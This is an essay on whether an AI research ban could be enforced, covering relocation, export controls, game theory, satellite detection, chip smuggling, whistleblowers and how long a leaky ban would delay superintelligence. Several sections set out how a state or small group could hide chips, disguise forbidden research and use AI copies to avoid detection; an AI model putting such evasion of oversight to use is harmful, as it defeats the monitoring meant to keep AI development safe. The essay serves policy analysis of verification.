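In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat renting a chip over the internet as exporting it. The bill then went to the Senate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that in November Chinese companies were trying to reserve chip capacity abroad before the rules tightened. They feared that a scandal around Jensen Huang, who has since left his post at Nvidia, would help the bill pass. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese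 AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relies on three unnamed people. It adds that smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia.

An American company could escape an American ban the same way. If the law covered only data centres in the United States, the company could keep its researchers in San Francisco and train its models in Johor, Malaysia. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid American companies and citizens to do the work anywhere, much as it already forbids them to bribe foreign officials. A researcher could then escape the ban only by leaving the country for good and finding an employer beyond the reach of American courts.

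The episode also shows how much control Washington has kept. Chinese companies had moved their computing to Malaysia and Indonesia, but they still depended on American chips. They were hurrying because they knew a Senate vote could cut off their access to the machines there.

### What cannot easily move

Miotti's case for a treaty relied on TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, but the chip supply chain has other bottlenecks. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Joining the memory to the processor requires a special form of packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that no other company can match TSMC at this in scale or quality.

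A laboratory that moves abroad can take the chips it owns, if customs allows it, but after that it has to buy from the same few companies as everyone else. If the United States banned the research, it could therefore use export controls to restrict the research abroad. It would first forbid sales of advanced chips to anyone doing the banned research, in any country. It would then extend the rule to rented chips, as the Remote Access Security Act would for China. Finally, it would restrict exports of chipmaking machines so that a country outside the ban could not replace the supply.

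Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, describe the strict version of such a system. Officials would track every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. By default, they would refuse any transfer of chips or chip-making equipment outside the system. If they could not track a factory's output, they would halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough for now, because so few factories exist and nobody could build one for frontier chips in secret.

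The system would need only four governments. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia and Micron, Taiwan could stop TSMC, the Netherlands could stop ASML, and South Korea could stop SK Hynix and Samsung. Together they could prevent nearly everyone else from expanding frontier AI research, whereas a treaty binding every possible host country would need dozens of signatures.

The four governments might not agree to enforce a ban through export controls, however. Current controls are meant to keep the United States and its friends ahead of China. Controls that enforced a ban would also have to cover France, the United Arab Emirates and any other friendly country that refused to join. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would lose some of their best customers, and three of the four governments would give up a large part of their countries' exports to prevent a danger that many of their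 citizens doubt.

The controls would also not affect chips that countries already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. That is only about 6%, but more than a hundred times the 10,000 chips that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. China also makes its own, less advanced AI chips, and a cut-off would give it a strong reason to improve them. Export controls would therefore do much more to stop a company from moving to a small country than to stop China from continuing its research.

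### When two countries would both stop

China, or the United States if China stopped first, is therefore the hard case for a ban. Whether a rival would continue the research depends on its goals and beliefs, and a game like Grace's can show how.

Give two countries, A and B, a choice between building superintelligence and stopping. A country that builds alone gains 4 units from its lead, and the other loses 4. If both build, neither gets a lead, and each loses 1 unit on the race. If anyone builds, there is also some chance of a disaster that costs each country 100. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. In the tables below, A's average result comes first and B's second. The first assumes that both governments put the chance of disaster at 1%:

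| 1% chance of disaster | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| A builds | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B stops (3 instead of 0) or builds (−2 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −2, although both would do better if both stopped. Promising to stop doesn't solve the problem, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

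Now let both governments believe that the chance of disaster is 10%, and change nothing else:

| 10% chance of disaster | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −14, −6 |
| A builds | −6, −14 | −11, −11 |

A now does better by stopping if B stops, but still prefers to build if B builds. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each country wants to stop if it is sure the other will. Joint restraint is stable, since neither side gains by cheating. A race is also stable, so two frightened governments could race only because neither trusts the other.

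The game changes when the chance of disaster passes 4%, where the expected loss from disaster equals the value of a lead. A government that valued a lead at 10 units would need to put the danger above 10%. The change therefore depends on governments believing that the winner of the race should expect to lose more than it gains, on average.

The second game also shows how much trust a government would need. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at *p* and the chance that B will stop at *q*. Stopping leaves A 100*p* − 4 units better off if B stops too, and 3 units worse off if B builds. A should therefore stop when *q* is greater than 3 ÷ (100*p* − 1). If the chance of disaster is 5%, A must be more than 75% sure that B will stop. At 10% the threshold falls to 33%, and at 50% to about 6%. Convincing governments of the danger would therefore make a treaty easier to verify, because they would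 accept weaker proof that others were complying.

Both countries have to believe the danger is serious for either to hold back. If country A puts the danger at 10% and country B puts it at 1%, B will build AI regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, will build it too. The website *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It answers that those odds are badly wrong and that leaders could come to see this. If some leaders never do, it adds, an alliance of powers that fear AI could threaten them.

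The first table shows how large such a threat would have to be. A government that puts the danger at 1% gains 3 units by building, whatever its rival does. A penalty worth more than 3 units, such as lost trade or the likely destruction of its data centres, would make it stop without changing its opinion of AI. A coalition could impose that on a small country with fairly small losses of its own. Imposing it on China or the United States might bring the coalition larger losses than the game allows for.

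Leahy and Alfour would address the problem of trust with agreements whose duties begin only after enough countries have joined, so no government would have to stop first. In the second table, this removes the outcome in which A stops and B builds. They fully accept the relocation objection to a proposal to ban new data centres in the United States alone, which they call unilateral disarmament. Yet they would have each country ban superintelligence itself without waiting for others, because they think no country could control one and so none would be giving anything up. These positions are consistent if they are right about control. But a national ban on superintelligence would do little by itself to stop a rival from building one, and they write that extinction is avoidable only if nobody builds one anywhere.

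Past cases give them little support. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers agreeing to hold back a powerful new weapon without having a substitute for it. Joy's favourite precedent, the United States giving up biological weapons, fits that pattern because the country already had nuclear ones. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute. But few military technologies have threatened to destroy the country that built them, so past cases mostly resemble the first table.

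The two governments' exchange in the summer of 2026 also fits the first table better. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale, meaning that it trained its own model on the other's answers. According to Caijing, he also said that Moonshot had trained on a cluster of GB300 chips in Thailand to get around American export controls. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China's progress came from self-reliance and a commitment to sharing, and that China opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons. He called for AI to develop in an open and inclusive way for the good of humanity.

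The argument was about who had copied whom and who could use which chips. Neither man spoke of losing control of AI, a danger both governments would have to believe in to reach an agreement. Two months later Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which suggests that his government did not believe in it. Governments that accuse each other of cheating can still negotiate, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons for decades, but those two agreed that a nuclear war would ruin them both.

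### Whether the objection also applies to ordinary regulation

Many people who oppose a ban because research would move abroad support licences, audits or safety tests instead. These also cost companies money and time, so the same objection seems to apply to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly agree. They think national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI, but expect them to work less well for its development, where countries may compete by weakening their rules.

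The distinction between use and development matters because a company can escape rules on development by moving abroad, but not rules on use. If a European law sets conditions for selling a model in Europe, a developer in Johor has to meet them just as one in Paris does. A law on what a laboratory in Europe may do stops applying once the laboratory leaves. An audit required before release is a condition of sale, so a company can't avoid it by moving. Research bans and licences required before training restrict development, so the objection that research would move abroad applies to both. It therefore applies to much of what moderate reformers want, including the pause that Marcus would accept and the licences that Aguirre proposes.

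Relocation is a much greater problem for a ban than for a modest rule, and the problem grows as the rule gets stricter. A company compares the cost of obeying with the cost of leaving. If an audit costs it $50 million and moving abroad would cost several billion, it will stay. A ban takes away the whole value of the forbidden work, so a company that wants to continue that work has much more reason to leave.

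Regulation also does some good even if part of the industry escapes it, because the companies that stay become safer, whereas a single successful project in another country could undo the whole benefit of a ban on superintelligence. This is a fair argument against a national ban, but national regulation has the same weakness if one careless project anywhere could kill everyone, since an audit in Paris would not stop a project in Johor. Critics who accept that danger and prefer national regulation still need a way to reach the countries that do not regulate, and the available means are the export controls, market restrictions and treaties that a ban would also need.

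## Could the research continue in secret?

A treaty signed by every major government could still fail if one of them, a company, or a few scientists continued the research in secret. Max More raised this objection in 2000, asking how governments could stop every hidden group, and Kurzweil expected a broad ban to drive the work underground. Some covert work would probably continue under any ban, but it would defeat the ban only if a project could build a superintelligence before anyone found and stopped it. The objection therefore depends on what resources such a project needs and how much of their use outsiders can detect.

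*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban. Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft agreement, plans for three possible violators: a state with a secret national project, a known AI company, and a small group of academics or amateurs.

### What each violator needs and what would expose it

A state can supply everything a large project needs, including thousands of chips, a building, electricity and experts. It can keep its own police and regulators away, and it controls many of the records that foreign inspectors would ask to see. Other governments might not know the project existed. But a project of this size gives off heat, uses a lot of power and employs people whom foreign agencies can recruit or overhear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped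 publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a ban stopped everyone from publishing AI research, other governments could not detect a secret project this way.

A known company already has the experts, the chips and the code. To break the rules, it would have to disguise forbidden research as permitted work, such as running existing models for customers. Inspectors would know where to look, and any of its employees could report it. Scher considers such companies generally law-abiding. A company also has to earn money, and if it sold a model better than the ban should have allowed, the improvement would be evidence that it had broken the rules.

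To continue the research in secret, a small group would need ideas, patience and a few chips. Its members might reject the ban on principle. Scher expects them to progress slowly or through a wholly new approach, if at all. They would leave almost no physical trace, though some might expose themselves by publishing results or organising events.

Few people could do this work. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers is a reasonable estimate, and far fewer could lead a major project. If Anyone Builds It cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of 150 people. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That would still leave far more research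 than Yudkowsky and Soares allow for when they guess that 99.9% of people would obey a ban on publishing.

### How little computing a new idea needs

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on training, because discovering a better method can take far less computing than training a leading model with it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used in the main stage of training two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. About half of the methods would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, half the number that the draft agreement would let people keep undeclared.

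The transformer is one of these methods. Its inventors' experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine, whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat them all in 28 hours.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported. Including earlier failed experiments would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer, and people working under a cap would probably find ways to test their ideas with less computing power. He could not include methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and he left out the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

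Computing requirements are also rising. Among experiments that used a significant amount of computing, the total has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A small group would then be unable to do most new work, though a state still could.

Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need a bigger cluster to learn which ones matter. A small hidden group could therefore collect promising methods without knowing which would work at full scale. The group would be most dangerous if its ideas reached someone with many more chips.

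Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A group that had secretly found such a method would have a high chance of being caught if it used the method on the world's largest clusters. The inspections would not catch a violator that had its own large, unmonitored cluster.

### A year with 10,000 hidden chips

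Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s and runs them for a year at 40% of their top speed. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $300 million, which is cheap for a state and far too much for a group of amateurs. Together they would perform

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^18 operations a second,

and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total would be about 1.26 × 10^26 operations. That is 126 times the draft agreement's limit for a single training run. The cluster would pass the limit in less than three days.

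Comparisons with existing models help show what the hidden cluster could train. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time to train. The hidden cluster would provide almost 88 million hours in a year, enough for nearly three such models. DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million hours on a related Nvidia chip, the H800, though some people doubt this figure. The hidden cluster could repeat that run in about 12 days. Training the leading models of 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by Barnett's figures, so the group could probably match them too.

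The hidden group could not keep up with an open competitor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, assumes that a laboratory with four times the research computing advances only twice as fast. On that assumption, a company with a million chips would advance ten times as fast as the hidden group. An open national project would be further ahead still. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could gather about 27 million H100 equivalents and perform some 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. That is more than 2,000 times the hidden group's total for a year.

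Comparing a hidden group with open competitors is less reassuring under a ban, because the ban would stop those competitors from advancing. The hidden group would only have to pass the point where everyone else stopped, and it could take its time. However, it could not use a whole year's computing on one model, because it would need some for experiments.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build a superintelligence, so it is unclear whether a hidden cluster could do it. The cluster could finish in under ten months if the task took 10^26 operations, but would need almost 800 years if it took 10^29. If better methods keep cutting the requirement threefold each year, however, 10^29 would fall to 10^26 in a little over six years. The case for restricting research as well as chips is strongest here, because better methods make a hidden cluster more dangerous, no matter who develops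 them.

### Finding the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can watch or switch off a known chip however low the limit is, and new chips come from a few factories. But a smaller hidden site is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building, and there are many more buildings to check.

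Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a building that holds 10,000 chips can be quite small but needs the kind of cooling normally used for a much larger one. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

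The 10-megawatt figure comes from one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every site below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Intelligence agencies have better images than the public does, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

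The worked example falls close to this line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13. A satellite would probably spot the site if nobody had disguised it. DeepSeek-V3 is a more worrying case because its training run exceeded the draft agreement's limit, yet satellites alone might well miss a similar one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 2,048 chips, which would draw less than 3 megawatts.

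Officials could combine the images with electricity records, building permits and visits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to realistically visit. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run about 100 H100s, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

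Satellite images can also be used to check what data center owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official accounts of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with satellite images and found that announcements and permits did not always match the actual construction. Analysts can only make this check if they know which site to look at.

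All of these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out that a state had a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect a site near the upper end to be hard to conceal.

### Accounting for the chips

Officials could also trace where each chip went. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings for only about 15% of the total, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips whose owners Epoch AI had not identified, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would therefore have roughly a million chips, a hundred times as many as the one in the example.

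The total is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that between July and September 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes with Google. An agreement that tracked every new chip would stop the number of untraced chips from growing, so the hard part would be counting the chips that already existed when it began.

Smuggling shows how difficult that count would be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

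Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the figure. For the first, it collected cases from indictments and news reports, including one in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The cases came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips in China and how many chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

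The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found between 10% and 80% of it, with a middle estimate of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The amounts that investigators can document shipment by shipment are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million.

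The documented cases of smuggling equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself, which implies that the legal total was around 1.2 million H100 equivalents. This is close to the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, so their figure probably leaves out smuggled chips, and some of the chips with no known owner may be in Chinese data centres.

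By the middle estimate, enough chips were smuggled to fill 66 clusters like the one in the example, so the controls have missed a great many. But the smugglers only had to get the chips past customs. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, and the buyers could install them in ordinary data centres without hiding them from their own government. Under a treaty, China would have to declare those chips. It could find most of them if it wanted the treaty to work, but if it wanted to cheat, it would already have several hundred thousand chips that appeared in no seller's records.

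The team behind Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown has tried to estimate how much computing a state could secretly set aside. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. This assumes a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal and left the United States without clear evidence. The range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's earlier count. The team says it remains very uncertain and that its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Still, the range suggests that 10,000 chips is a modest assumption for a large state.

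### Whistleblowers, intelligence and inspection

Because buildings and chips can escape notice, much of the verification depends on watching people. Scher lists 28 possible checks. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, such as former AI laboratories, and five examine what monitored chips are doing. The other three are meant to stop people from building or spreading AI that can do AI research, and to keep the best existing methods and data from leaking.

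Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects. A treaty could give insiders a safe way to report violations and an incentive to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

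The chance that somebody reports a secret project rises quickly with the number of people involved. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *N* people would do so is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 87% for 200 people and 10% for ten. The 1% is invented, and the real figure may be lower because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

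Intelligence agencies can look for secret research without waiting for a volunteer to come forward, by intercepting messages, following payments for chip rentals and recruiting informants. A treaty could protect some of this work. Arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was among the most closely guarded programmes in history, but according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed the Soviet Union information on the design of the plutonium bomb and on enriching uranium. Most of them acted from political conviction. A scientist who believed that a secret AI project might kill everyone would have at least as strong a motive to reveal it.

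Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher suggests that better lie detectors could help, though he notes that scientists have not shown that current ones are reliable. Police could run sting operations, posing as recruiters for an illegal project. To search a suspected site, inspectors might need a warrant from an international judge accepted by the host country. A search could turn up evidence, because researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments.

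Inspectors could monitor a known company much more closely. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI treaty could require the same at former AI laboratories. Scher also proposes using software to screen a company's code and flag anything that looks like forbidden research, so that inspectors would not have to read the company's trade secrets. Employees from several departments could regularly sign statements that no such research was under way, which would cost little but would not stop a determined liar.

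Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about detecting large projects, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months. They think states could eventually combine six kinds of check: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A violator would have to defeat all of them. But the three that rely on technology need much more research before they are hard to circumvent, so for now a treaty would depend mainly on the three that rely on people.

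### When AI does the research

Those three are also the checks that progress in AI would weaken most. Today a secret project needs computing and rare human experts. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only computing. In the example above, a project that replaced 190 of its 200 people with AI would cut its yearly risk of exposure from 87% to 10%.

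Tracking the 150 people who could lead a major project would also lose much of its value, because a violator could run as many copies of a capable model as its chips allowed. Watching for job changes, interviewing researchers and offering them asylum would not work on the copies. A small group would gain the most, since it could use models in place of experts it could not hire, but it would still need chips to run the models and test their ideas.

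Scher's remedies shift monitoring from scientists to chips. Software on monitored chips could read users' prompts and the model's answers, and flag attempts at forbidden research. This raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely surveilling scientists. Inspectors could also restrict chips to approved models. But users might disguise their work, and nobody can yet prove that a given model is unable to do AI research. Neither check would cover a hidden cluster, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

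Governments could instead try to prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research. This would have been easier a few years ago, before models had any of this ability. METR found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, which suggests that some models now have some of it, and a state could steal one or keep a copy of its own.

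An early agreement would therefore be easier to verify than a late one. *Additional research for Plan A* likewise calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the deal begins after AI has started to drive its own progress. Opponents can fairly reply that the best time may already have passed.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest precedent for the objection that banned research could continue in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines but secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it came to employ roughly 30,000 people.

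Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little firm evidence. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was part of the wider programme, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American experts toured several sites in January 1991, and their hosts still denied everything. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

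So a state hid a forbidden programme with tens of thousands of staff for about 15 years. If Biopreparat employed an average of only 10,000 people over that period, they worked 150,000 person-years before somebody as senior as Pasechnik exposed it. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 people would last 750 years on average before someone exposed it. The 1% in the earlier example looks far too high for a closed dictatorship, where most scientists could not leave the country and many knew only their own part of the work.

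The precedent is a weaker test of the draft agreement, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and no means of verification. The equipment was also easier to pass off as civilian, since a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make a vaccine. Many ordinary suppliers could build a fermenter, whereas advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Biopreparat therefore shows that a state can keep a great many people quiet, but it is weaker evidence about whether a state could hide a large stock of chips that had been counted under a treaty.

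Alibek said that Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped, but the Soviet Union could not confirm it. Inspections might have removed that excuse, though a government that wanted the weapons anyway could have found another.

### Inspections that nobody has demanded

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host has no right to refuse. In June 2026 Scher reported that no country had ever demanded such an inspection.

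It is hard to tell why members have not demanded inspections. The threat of one may have deterred some violations. But the treaty organisation's investigators found that Syrian forces attacked people with sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013, and even then members relied on special investigations instead of demanding an inspection. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it came to suspect the site, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It may also expect a demand in return. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their own proposed agreement could leak sensitive information, which would especially worry a country with secret military data centres.

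Banned AI research could be harder to prove after the fact than the use of chemical weapons, which leave residues that inspectors can find weeks later. Inspectors who reached a data centre late would still find the chips, but might not be able to tell what the chips had been used for. A ban would therefore have to treat undeclared chips as a violation in themselves, as the draft agreement does.

The chemical treaty does have one advantage over the draft agreement, which is that its inspections are harder to block. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to block it within 12 hours. Under the draft agreement, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites without another country's support. Scher and colleagues could adopt the chemical treaty's rule, though both countries might then refuse to sign.

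### How soon a violation must come to light

Detection helps only if other countries still have time to respond. Gan models two powers that have paused, with one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that waits two years before cheating needs only 5.7 months.

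The less time a cheater would need to catch up, the more monitoring the leader needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in the nineteenth month of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. Gan takes several of the inputs from a fictional scenario and assumes others, so the dates are only illustrative. The trend is more certain, because a cheater with more computing will need less time to catch up.

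Biopreparat went on for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected, but an AI agreement of the kind Gan describes would have to expose a violation within months. The draft agreement would allow more time to detect violations if its council capped chip production, because the computing available to a cheater would then stop doubling. Improvements in training methods would still shorten that time unless the ban on research also held.

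## Would a ban that leaks lower the risk or raise it?

Some AI research would escape almost any ban by moving abroad or continuing in secret. This doesn't settle whether the ban would make humanity safer, though opponents often treat it as decisive. The research that escaped might take decades longer to reach superintelligence, which would give safety researchers more time, but it might also produce a more dangerous system than law-abiding companies would have built.

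### A simple test

A ban can change both the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and the chance that the result is a disaster. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance of disaster, so a ban lowers the risk if

(chance of building under the ban) × (chance of disaster if built that way)

is less than the same product without a ban. Both products have to cover the same period, such as the next 50 years. The figures in this table are invented:

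| | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of disaster if so | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Ban with fewer leaks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Ban with more leaks | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Ban that only causes delay | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 |

The ban with fewer leaks lowers the risk, even though it has a 30% chance of failing and makes any superintelligence that does emerge two and a half times as dangerous. If the chance of failure rises to 40%, the ban raises the risk. The break-even chance of failure is 0.18 ÷ 0.5, or 36%.

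The ban in the last row delays superintelligence but doesn't make it less likely to arrive. Researchers use the extra time to make it safer, so such a ban would cut the risk by a quarter even though it failed at its stated purpose.

People who agree about how many projects a ban would miss can still disagree about whether to have one, because how much the leaks matter depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be in careful hands. Suppose there is a 90% chance that careful developers build it without a ban, and that only reckless ones would build it under a ban. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might put the chance of disaster at 95% if a careful developer builds it. Even if a reckless developer made disaster certain, a ban would then lower the risk as long as it cut the chance of building below 85.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% for careful developers and 20% for reckless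 ones would need the ban to cut the chance of building below 9%.

### How much time a leaky ban would buy

Scher's informal estimate is that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The resulting delay depends on how progress responds to effort. If the two are proportional, a field with a quarter of the effort moves at a quarter of the speed. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing most of them may cost less than that. If progress follows the square root of effort, a quarter of the effort still gives half the speed, which is what Gan's model assumes about computing. Ten years of progress at the old pace would then take:

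| Effort that remains | If progress is proportional to effort | If progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 32 years |
| 5% | 200 years | 45 years |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 100 years |

At 5%, for example, the two results are 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 and 10 ÷ √0.05 ≈ 45.

It isn't clear which rule would be more accurate once AI does the research. Many copies of one model would probably think of the same ideas, which favours the square-root rule. But a project with few chips could run fewer copies and fewer experiments, and both limits would slow it. Small experiments are also a poor guide to what works at full scale. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing holds research back. The square-root rule is the safer assumption for anyone planning a ban, because it gives the shorter delay.

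Both columns assume that the remaining effort stays constant, which AI makes unlikely. A ban works partly by frightening people out of the field, but the threat of prison does not deter copies of an AI model. Once AI can do the research, a project's effort grows whenever it gets more chips or a better model. Suppose the remaining effort starts at 5% and doubles every two years. Ten years of progress then takes about 12 years under either rule. If the effort doubles every five years, it takes 20 years under the square-root rule and 24 under the proportional one. The length of the delay therefore depends more on whether the remaining effort can grow than on which rule applies.

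The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, also gets years rather than centuries from a different calculation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He starts from an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped, a rogue project with 10% of their computing would catch up with them in a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half. He expects research to slow down during a halt, which would lengthen both times. If research ran at 22% of its old pace, the square-root figure for 5% of the effort, the two times would be about 10 and 20 years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing could be reasonably confident of at least a few years' delay.

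### The 2023 debate about a pause

The best-known arguments that a halt would backfire come from an online debate that the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023. Alexander (2023) reports in *Pause For Thought* that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might never end. David Manheim wanted an international regulator that could refuse to approve dangerous models. He replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good even if they don't achieve everything their drafters wanted.

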